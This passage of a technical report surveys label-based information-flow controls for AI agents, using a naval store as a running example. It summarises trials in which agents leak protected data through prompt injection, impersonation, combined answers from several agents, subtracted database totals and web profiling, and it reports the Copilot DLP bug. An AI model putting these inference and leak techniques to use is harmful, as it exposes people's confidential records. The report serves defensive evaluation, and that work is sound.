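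| FIDES | 18.8 | 41.3 | 50.1% | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 7.3 | 59.1% | 72.7% |

With unlimited approvals, Prudentia with GPT-5 completed 80 percent of tasks, or about 78, using about seven approvals. With the older GPT-4o, it needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, so planning around the labels seems to require a capable model. With GPT-4o, a task also cost roughly four to ten times as much with Prudentia as with the plain label-checking agent.

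Prudentia's policy lets an officer have the agent email data to people not cleared for it, without approval, as long as the context contains no untrusted text. A strict label system would require approval for these emails, but the totals include them among the approvals saved and don't report them separately.

### Labels on tools, and labels that outlast a task

SEAgent, presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, gives fixed labels to agents, tools and document databases. It records each call and message, including those between agents, in a graph of information flows, and checks the graph against policies that block a path, allow it or ask the user. An agent protected by SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one, while an earlier system that isolates each tool reduced task completion by up to 34 percent. No attack succeeded against SEAgent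 in the security tests, which covered hostile instructions and untrusted agents.

Fixed labels on whole databases work poorly for a store in which every record has its own label. The administrator would have to give all four records in the naval store a single label or split the store into separate databases.

SPA checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The planning model writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker follows the labels through it. A step inside a condition also takes the label of whatever the condition tests. For example, if the plan books a tug only when the leave list shows a recall, the booking is labeled Restricted with Personnel, and the checker rejects a plan that sends it to a Public address. SPA thus blocks leaks through the choice of action, which explicit secrecy allows. The planning model cannot revise a rejected plan, because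 an attacker could exploit repeated rejections and revisions.

After a task, SPA stores each result with its own label. In later tasks, the planning model sees only a description of the result that it wrote before the tool ran, so the description can't contain text from the record. Only the software that runs the plan can retrieve the contents, and it retrieves the label with them. If the agent looked up the fuel deadline and the leave list in the same session on Monday, the deadline can still be labeled Restricted with only the Supply category on Tuesday. In an agent that saves notes from its context, the deadline would also have the Personnel category.

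Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks, completion fell from 53.0 percent without label checks to 29.0 percent with them. When they split each task into two to five successive requests, completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. When SPA had stored an earlier result, later requests retrieved it in 89.9 percent of cases with the checks and 95.4 percent without them. Counting cases with no stored result as failures lowers these rates to 73.4 and 80.1 percent.

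The checker rejected about 53 percent of the single-request runs, mostly because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. A better planning model might write fewer faulty plans, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

Checking in advance also causes difficulty when records are labelled individually, because the check runs before the search returns a record. SPA therefore assigns each tool a minimum label for its results. For this agent, a search tool covering the whole naval store would need the label Restricted with both categories, the highest it might return. Even the result of a timetable lookup would then be labelled Restricted. The administrator could avoid this by providing a separate search tool for each label.

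### After a refusal

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) study how an agent can continue after the check refuses a call. Reading more data can't help, because reading only raises the context label. They prove that, in their model, a call refused because of its recipient can proceed only if someone approves the release, an approved program transforms the data, or an approved procedure settles an unknown label.

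The APPA system checks each call twice. Before the call, it computes the label that the context would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in one operation. A tool that fetches the leave list and emails it to the harbour office would pass a check on the agent's current Public label, and the email would be sent before the label rose. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before it enters the context, in case it is more sensitive than the tool's description indicated.

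When APPA refuses a call, it lists the available remedies. If the agent has read the leave list and needs to send the harbour office a time for a tug, the duty officer can approve that exact message. The approval is valid once and doesn't lower the context label, so a second message needs another approval.

The agent can also avoid the higher label by reading the list in a temporary *child branch*, which starts with a copy of the conversation and the same label as its parent. The branch reads the list and returns an answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as a yes or no, a number within set limits or a choice from set options. The software then discards the branch. The parent keeps its label only if the administrator has declared that such answers may carry the lower label. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that checking the form of an answer doesn't declassify it, because even a choice among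 a few options carries some information.

The researchers who tested APPA used Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios they had written themselves. They ran each scenario five times under each of two sets of instructions, for 200 runs per model. APPA completed 88 percent of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 89.5 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 90 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agents without effective checks completed 90 to 92.5 percent, so APPA's completion rate was only slightly lower. None of APPA's 600 runs ended in a successful attack, though they repeat only 20 scenarios.

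Two configurations based on FIDES completed 36 to 46 percent of the same tasks. That comparison is weak because the policies Kravchenko and colleagues gave FIDES lacked several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of approvals. Removing parts of APPA gives better evidence. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 35 percent of tasks without the suggested remedies and 56.5 percent without child branches. It still prevented every attack. On an independent benchmark of 24 tasks, APPA completed 64 to 77 percent, depending on the model and instructions, but with DeepSeek both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA.

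### Rules in the instructions or outside the model

Instead of using label-tracking controls, an organisation could instruct the model not to disclose private data. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, compared such instructions with FlowSeal, a check that runs outside the model. Their agent, built on DeepSeek-V3.2, looks after one person's private records and receives requests from other people.

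FlowSeal keeps a register of private records and their permitted recipients. When a tool returns one of those records, the software marks it as read. It then intercepts every call that writes or shares something, allowing messages to trusted recipients and stopping those to blocked ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model compares the proposed message with the marked records and labels it safe or blocked. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so it isn't exposed to the user's arguments there.

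The table shows one of the tests, which ran 105 scenarios three times each. Another model judged how many sensitive items leaked and, in a separate set of harmless requests, how many tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify consent | 31.8% | 75.9% |
| The same as a strict sequence of steps | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| A further refined version of the steps | 51.8% | 60.7% |
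| General privacy instructions | 89.9% | 56.8% |
| A second model that filters outgoing messages | 62.2% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The instructions failed when the model didn't recognise a message as a request for data, because it then never applied the rules. The strict sequence leaked 3 percent or less on the kinds of request its designers had anticipated. FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent in all eight tests.

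The fall in leaks from 52.2 to 0.5 percent and the near-tie in completed tasks are comparisons with different baselines. Under the instructions that gave the 52.2 percent leak rate, agents completed only 44.7 percent of harmless tasks, so FlowSeal did better on both measures. The baseline that completed 75.9 percent leaked 31.8 percent. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES or any other label-tracking agent, so the results support using a check outside the model but don't show which design is best.

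The researchers also removed parts of FlowSeal one at a time. When the software refused every message to an unknown recipient instead of having the second language model decide whether to release it, leakage was 1.3 percent and the agent completed no harmless tasks. Every recipient in the simulation was unknown, and the data owners ignored requests for permission, so an agent that had read a private record could not write to anyone. When the software let all those messages through, the agent completed 79.4 percent of harmless tasks, but leakage was 24.9 percent. FlowSeal's usefulness in this test therefore came entirely from the second model's decisions.

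FlowSeal also withheld data it should have released. In another experiment, the owner agreed to share the data whenever the agent asked. Agents with instruction-based rules or the message filter delivered 61 to 86 percent of the requested items, while FlowSeal delivered 32.7 percent, partly because it asked for consent less often. Its extra calls added about 18 percent to the cost of a run and 37 percent to the time.

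### Who assigns the labels and who releases data

Every guarantee in these systems assumes correct labels. In their survey, Zhou and Zhang write that such controls depend on label accuracy and release rules, among other things. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues inferred them. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, information an administrator wouldn't have.

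The owner can fill in FlowSeal's register, or it can be drawn from existing file permissions. APPA lets a tool without a label run and treats the result's label as unknown until a later call depends on it. An approved procedure must then supply the label, or the call fails. This makes it easier to introduce labels gradually, but moves the decision about the label to whoever wrote the procedure.

The records in the naval store already have labels, which removes much of this work. Somebody still has to label the destinations, for instance the notice board as Public and the supply log as Restricted with Supply. If an administrator labels a shared folder Secret although Public readers can open it, the check will let the agent copy anything into it. Girrens and Wang leave the effect of wrong policies on SPA to future research.

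Letting a language model decide on releases weakens the proof. Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never sends private content to an unauthorised place unless the second model wrongly answers "safe". They report that this model sometimes misses paraphrases and sometimes blocks harmless messages that mention a record by name. The leakage rates above measure how often such errors occur in their scenarios, but they don't limit how much a single error can release, which could be the whole leave list.

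APPA also lets a language model approve releases, but only within limits the administrator sets. For example, an approver could be allowed to send tug times to the harbour office but have no authority over Secret records. Fixed-form answers set a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, as long as the software counts them. Costa and colleagues left fixed-form answers out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

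### Private, public and ordered levels

FlowSeal's labels have three levels, for outsiders, the agent's own memory and the owner's private data. The middle level describes where the data is, not how sensitive it is, so the test in effect covers only private against public data. FIDES and APPA mostly use sets of permitted readers for secrecy and a separate scale for trust. SPA accepts any finite set of levels and categories, but most of the plans it rejected failed on trust. Bhattarai and Vu propose, without a trial, three ordered levels and a label for each channel through which an agent replies. A public chat would have the lowest level and a company's own chat the middle one.

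Tests with reader sets still provide relevant evidence, because security labels can be translated into them. For a label a, let R(a) be the set of people whose clearances dominate a. A clearance dominates the join of two labels exactly when it dominates both, so

R(a ⊔ b) = R(a) ∩ R(b).

This is the intersection rule for reader sets, so the checks in FIDES and APPA would give the same result with these sets as with the labels, as long as the software updates the sets whenever someone's clearance changes.

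The completion rates from these trials don't carry over to hierarchical labels. In an office benchmark, most messages go to people who may already see the data, but a naval agent might read Restricted records all day and have to write to Public destinations every hour. The more levels and categories its records have, the more often its context label will block destinations it needs to write to. None of these trials tested an agent on records at Public, Restricted and Secret and counted how often it wrote to too low a level, or how many of its tasks the check refused.

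## Trials of agents inferring hidden items from permitted data

An ideal reasoner with the fuel order and the leave list would put the chance that the frigate sails at 73 percent, and no label check would prevent this inference. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models and other learned methods make such inferences.

A correct answer in these experiments doesn't prove that the model inferred the hidden item from permitted data. The model might have memorized it in training, or the system might have leaked it. A useful experiment therefore needs to control for both.

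### Secrets divided among several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) presents 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table and no single table contains the secret. In one, the tables match customer numbers to names, customers to purchases, and customers to insurance claims. Someone who questions all the agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The equivalent in the naval store would be separate agents for the fuel depot, personnel office and harbour, each answering one harmless question.

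The asker was an agent built on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. It received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results show how much questioning can extract, but not whether the model could have found the plan itself. The scenarios were invented and the agents had access only to their own tables, so the successes came from combining permitted answers, not from memory.

Each sensitive scenario had a harmless counterpart in which combining the answers served a legitimate purpose. The table shows how often each defence protected the secret and how often the harmless task still succeeded.

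| What the answering agents had | Qwen3-32B: secret kept / harmless task done | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| Also their own record of earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also an estimate of what the asker knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
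| List and record, with several votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| List and a record shared by all agents, who vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In the first row, Qwen and Gemini let the asker reach the secret exactly as often as the harmless answer, 68.9 percent of the time for Qwen and 65.9 percent for Gemini. They evidently did not distinguish between the two, and when the asker did not reach the secret, the model had probably just failed to complete the task.

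The list of sensitive combinations was the closest these trials came to raising the label of a revealing combination. It barely helped Qwen or Gemini, probably because each agent saw only its own conversation and could not tell which pieces the asker already had. Estimating the asker's aims blocked far more, but lowered Qwen's and Gemini's success on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 points. The shared record blocked almost as much, with no measurable drop in success on harmless tasks. With so few scenarios, differences of a few points could be chance. The best performer, Gemini with the shared record, handled both halves of a pair correctly only 61.8 percent of the time.

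A shared record creates a labelling problem that Patil and colleagues did not have to face. In the naval store, the record would contain answers from the depot and the personnel office, so its label would be Restricted with both categories. The depot's agent, cleared only for Supply, could not read it. A separate monitor with a higher clearance would have to keep the record and do the voting.

### Databases that answer one question at a time

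Agents that write database queries can reveal hidden data when a user asks for a series of totals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested six such systems, two of them commercial services. The policy protected individual records or fields but allowed each query on its own. In one example, the attacker subtracts one permitted total from another to find a single taxpayer's tax.

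The attacker asked the questions step by step in 25 attempts, and in another 25 set one broad goal and left the agent to plan the queries itself. The table gives the success rates for the two commercial services and for DB-GPT, an open-source system, with four language models.

| System | Attacker asks step by step | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
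| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

With 25 attempts, each one accounts for four percentage points of the success rate, and no successes is compatible with a true rate of up to 11 percent. The experiment also doesn't separate inference from direct reads of forbidden data. Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, and they link these attacks to shared database accounts that can read more than the user may, so some successes may have been direct reads. They tested no defence, though they recommend tracking what a whole session has disclosed and list query budgets among the missing controls.

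Another approach is to train the model to refuse. ShieldSQL, the benchmark that accompanies *SAFENLIDB*, gives a model a rule such as "do not reveal names together with learning disabilities", the earlier questions and the current one, and the model must answer or refuse. Of the 540 conversations, 292 are attacks. GPT-4o refused about 69 percent of the attacks and answered 91 percent of the harmless questions. It refused 92 percent of the attacks that subtract one group from another, but only half of those that draw inferences from aggregates. Guard, an agent that checks each query after another model writes it, refused 73 to 90 percent of the harmless questions, depending on its underlying model.

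SAFENLIDB's own model, a trained version of the small Llama 3 8B, refused about 85 percent of the attacks and answered 84 percent of the harmless questions. The benchmark favours this model because the same process generated both the benchmark and the model's training data. On SecureSQL, an older and independent test, the model classified 64.4 percent of cases correctly, against 60.2 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for random guessing. Most of the methods became less accurate as conversations grew longer, so relying on a model to interpret the history is a weak substitute for keeping a separate record of what the user has learned. *CAMP* (2026) proposes a mechanism of that kind, which masks details in a conversation according to the combined risk of the details revealed so far.

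### What remains after deletion

An administrator can also delete the sensitive facts and let the agent search the rest. Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026), in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, tested this on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. The graph has 14,541 entities and 310,116 links. They hid one kind of link, such as the one between films and their genres, and trained a program to restore it. The program was given anonymous numbers instead of names, so it could not use knowledge of films. It relied on five measurements for each pair of entities, such as how many links each one has and how many linked entities they have in common.

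In the first test, the program's average precision was 0.949, where 1 means that every true link ranks above every false one and random ranking gives 0.030. But the program learned from labels taken from the complete graph, which a real attacker would not have. In a more realistic test, the attacker knew the genres of about 70 percent of the films. The program's top prediction was a correct genre for 74 percent of the remaining 563 films. The rate was 46 percent for award nominations and zero for a rare relation with only three test cases.

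The study doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common genre. One of its examples gives drama 850 links, so this guess might often be right. The attack was much more successful for films in popular genres (92 percent) than in unpopular ones (43 percent). Deleting the same kind of link everywhere therefore doesn't protect every record equally. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest adapting the protection to each entity but did not test any defence.

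In the naval store, a similar program could use old records and published sailing dates to estimate how strongly each sign predicts a departure, with no built-in knowledge of ships.

Deletion is harder in prose, because a sentence can imply a fact without stating it. For *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) collected 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. They listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the texts and marked those that broke a written security policy. After a model redacted a text, another model judged which statements a reader could still infer.

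Blanking out sensitive words removed 36 to 52 percent of the sensitive statements and kept 73 to 85 percent of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text removed more. GPT-5 mini removed the most, 80.9 percent after two rounds of rewriting, but kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless content. A reader could still infer about one sensitive statement in five.

The judge may have seen these well-known emails in training and "inferred" facts it had memorized. Jeon and colleagues checked for this by removing the supporting passages. The judge still accepted 2.6 percent of the statements, so memorization can explain only a small part of what remained.

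In another test, GPT-4.1 nano redacted texts that arrived one piece at a time. It removed 55.2 percent of the sensitive statements, compared with 64.1 percent when it saw the whole text, because some passages became revealing only when read with later ones.

### Facts gathered outside the store

Some permitted information lies outside the data store. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how much an agent could learn about a person from public web pages, given only the person's name and employer. The 30 subjects of the main test were computer scientists who had agreed to take part.

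The researchers tested models with and without web access to separate memorized facts from gathered ones. Without web access, at most 7 percent of each model's facts were correct, and three of the five models refused most requests. With web access and the researchers' own agent software, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93 percent were correct. The agent took 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per person. Human analysts found 15 facts, all correct, in about 18 minutes. In a second test on 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, an agent using GPT-4.1 gave 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of them.

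These accuracy figures include many facts, such as job titles and publications, that were stated openly on a page, so they don't measure how often the agent's inferences succeeded. The agent did make some deductions, such as working out one volunteer's weekly travel routine and approximate income from public posts that stated neither. The volunteer confirmed both.

Instructions to refuse privacy-invasive work had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues tried them on four models at four stages of the task, and in 15 of the 16 combinations the models never refused. In the remaining combination, GPT-4o refused 6.9 percent of requests. Each step looked like routine data processing, so the models did not recognise it as an invasion of privacy. False information planted on the subjects' own pages disrupted at most 0.23 percent of attempts.

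A naval agent with web access could similarly combine the fuel order with crew members' posts or a harbour pilot's published schedule. The store's labels don't cover these pages, so the navy's label checks can't limit what the agent reads there.

### Deductions that appear in ordinary answers

An agent may also reveal a deduction that nobody asked for. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 fictional cases in which an agent remembers several conversations with a user. The conversations reveal something sensitive only when combined, for example that the user attends a counselling programme at a particular clinic on a particular date. The user later requests something ordinary, such as a packing list, that the agent can provide without mentioning the sensitive information.

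The researchers tested six memory systems with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole sensitive fact. The disclosure rate was 22.9 percent when the model saw every conversation in full and between 5.9 and 13.9 percent with the memory systems. It was zero without any history, so the disclosures came from the records rather than the model's general knowledge. These rates count only the deductions the model volunteered, and it may have made others without stating them.

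In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that connect the records but left the sensitive service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 25.6 to 8.7 percent when the model saw the original conversations as separate items. The navy could use different code names for the frigate in the fuel order and the leave list so that an agent could not tell that both concern the same ship, but the depot would still have to know which ship to fuel.

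The table shows five defences on two of the memory systems, with the share of cases disclosed and the share of tasks completed.

| Defence | A-Mem: disclosed / completed | MemGPT: disclosed / completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 20.1% | 11.1% / 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% / 20.2% | 5.9% / 20.9% |
| Masking personal details | 0% / 5.2% | 0% / 7.0% |
| Removing the connecting names | 5.6% / 19.2% | 1.4% / 20.6% |
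| One record per task instead of up to five | 0% / 13.2% | 0% / 16.0% |
| Second model that filters the answer | 0% / 27.8% | 0.3% / 28.1% |

The only budget these studies tested was a limit of one record. It works because one record is never enough for the deduction, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need two. Like an audit of each user's questions, it fails if the requests are spread over several sessions or users.

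The filter seems to improve secrecy. The agent also completed more tasks with it, but most of the extra tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information. There was no such gain on tasks judged on their content. The filter was also given a description of what each task permitted the agent to disclose, which someone would have to supply in practice.

A filter that looks for stated secrets can miss implied ones. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for implied secrets by giving a separate model only the assistant's reply to a routine request, such as booking a hotel, and having it guess a sensitive fact about the user. An agent's actions can also reveal secrets. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) gives a model only the web searches that a research agent sends out and has it try to infer private company information. It then uses the model's estimate as a penalty when training the agent.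 For the naval agent, such a model might infer a departure from searches for Friday's tides and tug prices.

The result of a trial depends on which model makes the inferences, since a stronger model may infer more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) measures how many of 24 personal attributes a model can infer from an agent's stored record. It therefore repeats the test with stronger models from other developers.

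As in simulatable auditing, a filter for the naval store should also have no access to the sailing order, so that its refusals cannot reveal the date.

### A direct test on a store with ordered labels

No study described here tests whether an agent cleared to one level can deduce records at a higher level in a store with ordered labels. Patil and colleagues use a list of forbidden combinations, Wang and colleagues protect particular fields, and Jeon and colleagues divide statements into sensitive and harmless. The other studies hide one kind of fact or use no access policy. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) also found no benchmark that tests an agent across its different data stores under a single privacy policy.

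They conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both inference across sessions and leaks from combined answers. It can record which sources contributed to an answer, but the join rule would still release the naval deduction. Stopping it would take an additional rule that labels the combination Secret. None of these trials measured such a rule on ordered labels, and writing one could take a lot of work. A store with 1,000 Restricted records has 499,500 pairs to consider, not counting groups of three.

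A direct test could use several thousand ship-weeks. For each one, a program would decide at random whether the ship sails, then generate a timetable, a fuel order and a leave list with known probabilities. If the ship sails, the program would also write a Secret sailing order. The ships and ports would be invented, and the probabilities would vary between ports, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about navies.

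Because the probabilities are known, the researchers could calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude at each clearance. The results below use the ratios from the theory and assume a week when every sign points to a departure.

| Clearance | Records it may read | Ideal estimate that the frigate sails |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Timetable | 25% |
| Restricted, Personnel | Timetable, leave list | 57% |
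| Restricted, Supply | Timetable, fuel order | 67% |
| Restricted, both categories | All three | 89% |
| Secret, both categories | All three and the sailing order | 100% |

The agent should give a probability, which the researchers can compare with an ideal reasoner's. Counting correct yes-or-no answers would be a poor measure of inference. If the ship sails one week in ten, always answering "it stays" would be right 90 percent of the time, while an ideal reasoner with the fuel order and the leave list would be right only 93 percent of the time. If half the weeks in the test were sailing weeks and the agent knew this, guessing would score 50 percent and the ideal reasoner 82 percent.

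Several controls would show where a correct answer came from:

- The agent answers without any records, which measures its prior knowledge.
- The researchers delete the sailing order but leave the permitted records unchanged. If the agent's answers change, the system is leaking, perhaps through response times or search scores.
- The agent also guesses the destination from sixteen equally likely ports. The permitted records contain nothing about it, so a success rate reliably above one in sixteen would also point to a leak.

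Detecting a five-percentage-point change in a success rate of about 80 percent would take roughly 1,000 weeks in each condition. Some runs should include several years of old fuel orders, leave lists and ship movements to measure how much an archive helps the agent estimate the ratios.

The researchers could then repeat the test with each defence: a limit on records per user, a Secret label on the revealing combination, an instruction to refuse, and a second model that estimates, without seeing the sailing order, what an answer reveals. They would also count how many ordinary supply tasks the agent completes with each one. Some tasks should need one record and others both, such as checking that enough of the crew will be back on board to take on fuel on Thursday. Others should end with the agent posting a message on the Public notice board. The researchers could count the agent's attempts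 to write to too low a level, and have a separate model estimate the sailing date from the notices alone.

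## Reports from deployed systems

Companies already let AI assistants search mail and files that carry security labels. Reports from this use are less exact than the trials because nobody controlled the conditions or counted the attempts, but they show how label checks fail in working products.

### Confidential mail in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat uses a person's own mail and files to answer their questions. An organisation can write a *data loss prevention* (DLP) rule that tells it to skip items with a particular label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential despite such rules. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the fault was in the chat's "work tab". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that it affected the Drafts and Sent Items folders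 but not inboxes. Knutsson, in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, attributes it to a coding error. Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February and told Knutsson that it had sent a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

Microsoft told Knutsson that the user had written the emails, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes privacy breaches to the bug. Microsoft has an interest in describing the bug mildly, but its account specifies which emails Copilot could reach, whereas an AI wrote the OECD's summary. TechRadar points out that sent messages probably include whole threads, and so text that other people wrote.

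The organisation had cleared the assistant for less than its user, but Copilot Chat behaved as if only the user's clearance counted. A search with the meet of the two clearances would have left these emails out. The assistant therefore made a forbidden read, even if everyone who saw a summary could have opened the original email. Confidential text reached a service that the organisation had excluded, and a user could easily have pasted a summary into a message to someone else.

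These reports show that a label check can fail in a widely used product. A failure rate can't be calculated from them because Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the bug affected. The bug's duration is also unclear. Knutsson writes that Copilot began reading the emails on 21 January, but TechRadar and Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, give that as the date the bug was first identified, so it may have started earlier.

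Side channels and inferences are harder to notice than direct leaks. An author can recognise a summary of his own confidential email, but a timing attack leaves only permitted searches in the log, and an agent that deduces a ship's sailing date from a fuel order and a leave list leaves no unusual trace. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

### What a label does in Copilot

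A label's name doesn't stop Copilot from reading a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, tells administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot. If no rule does, a file can be marked Highly Confidential and have no Copilot setting that acts on the label. Bertram lists citations, titles and files that users upload with a question among the things that still leak once a rule is in place. A title alone can reveal a lot. For example, a citation to a sailing order called "Frigate to Bergen, Friday" would give away most of the order.

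Microsoft extended these controls in 2026. A setting in Purview, its product for managing labels, now keeps labelled files out of every content-analysis feature in supported versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to WindowsForum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). The setting applies automatically to existing labels.

A rule based on labels misses unlabelled files. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant if the system already classes them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027.

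Copilot also labels the files it generates. Since 1 July 2026, they inherit the highest label among the data used, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). Kusenberg, an IT consultant, had Copilot turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report. Copilot labelled the report Highly Confidential, although he never opened the label menu.

For labels in a single ranking, this rule is the same as Denning's join. It falls short when labels also have categories. Suppose the navy had one Restricted label for Supply and another for Personnel, and a file drew on both the fuel order and the leave list. Neither label is higher, so a rule that picks one of the existing labels would give the file only one of the two. If it picked the Supply label, people cleared for Supply alone might be able to read about cancelled leave.

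### Label tracking in Microsoft's agents

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it is bringing the research of Costa and colleagues into its products. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see the figures, has also emailed Alex. Only Alex may read both emails, so once the agent has read them, it can't answer Marco without asking first. It could reply without asking if Priya had copied Marco on her email. Because of label creep, the check would also hold back a reply to Marco that had nothing to do with sales, even though the agent has read only two emails.

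The labels travel through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to outside tools. GitHub's server for this protocol can now mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. With only those two secrecy values, a check can't distinguish a repository open to 500 employees from one open to five. Microsoft's format also allows lists of permitted readers, which could represent security labels.

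GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, keeps a context label if the user switches on an experimental feature. The feature doesn't yet cover every tool, or servers other than GitHub's. Developers who build agents with Microsoft Agent Framework can add label checks by changing a few settings, and the framework then either blocks a forbidden call or asks a person. For tools that supply no labels, Microsoft suggests cautious assumptions, such as treating everything behind a login as private and sending only public text to tools that consult outside sources.

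Microsoft also publishes an example policy for posting in a Teams channel. Like the policy Kolluri and colleagues used, it lets any message through if the agent's context is free of untrusted text. Otherwise the software looks up the channel's members and asks the user for approval if any of them would see something new. In a store with security labels, an administrator would have to put the membership check first, or a naval agent that had read only the leave list could post it to a channel that includes the whole harbour.

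Microsoft calls these systems prototypes and reports no figures on how often the checks block a call or miss a leak in use.

### Search shared between customers

*Securing the Agent*, by two engineers at Red Hat, comes closer to a deployed system. Its framework, OGX, runs in production at companies in telecommunications, finance, insurance and other industries, but the engineers ran their tests on 300 invented documents belonging to three departments.

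In *Securing the Agent*, none of the 300 probes in each arrangement returned another department's documents when the system checked permissions before the search and filtered the results. Nearly all did without these controls. The paper also reports 90 attempts to persuade the system to leak information, for example by impersonating someone with more authority. Between 62 and 80 percent succeeded without the permission check and none succeeded with it, since a deceived model can't leak a document that the search never returned.

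The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the language model took several seconds. The check worked equally well in the user's application and on the server, but a hostile user can alter the application to skip it. The engineers therefore recommend running the whole agent loop on the server, even though this setup handled only about half as many requests per second under heavy load.

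They also measured how post-filtering affects search accuracy in a database that can't filter during the search. The search found every correct result in its top five when the store held 100 passages, but only 0.2 percent of them when it held 50,000. Other departments' documents stayed protected, but the search was practically useless at the larger size.

The guarantee excludes timing and other side channels, so it would not cover the attack that Espiritu and Cash ran on PostgreSQL. It also does not protect against an operator with access to the machines, or cover any information the model retained from training.

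### Classified networks

The US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, grades its computing environments by *Impact Level*. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini cleared for Level 5. DefenseScoop (2026) describes Level 5 as the highest authorisation for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The department counted 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months.

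In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements to run commercial models on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists seven companies, and *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) adds Oracle. An official quoted in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) said the department planned to offer more models at all classification levels. In September, suppliers, deployment methods and security levels still differed between workspaces, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

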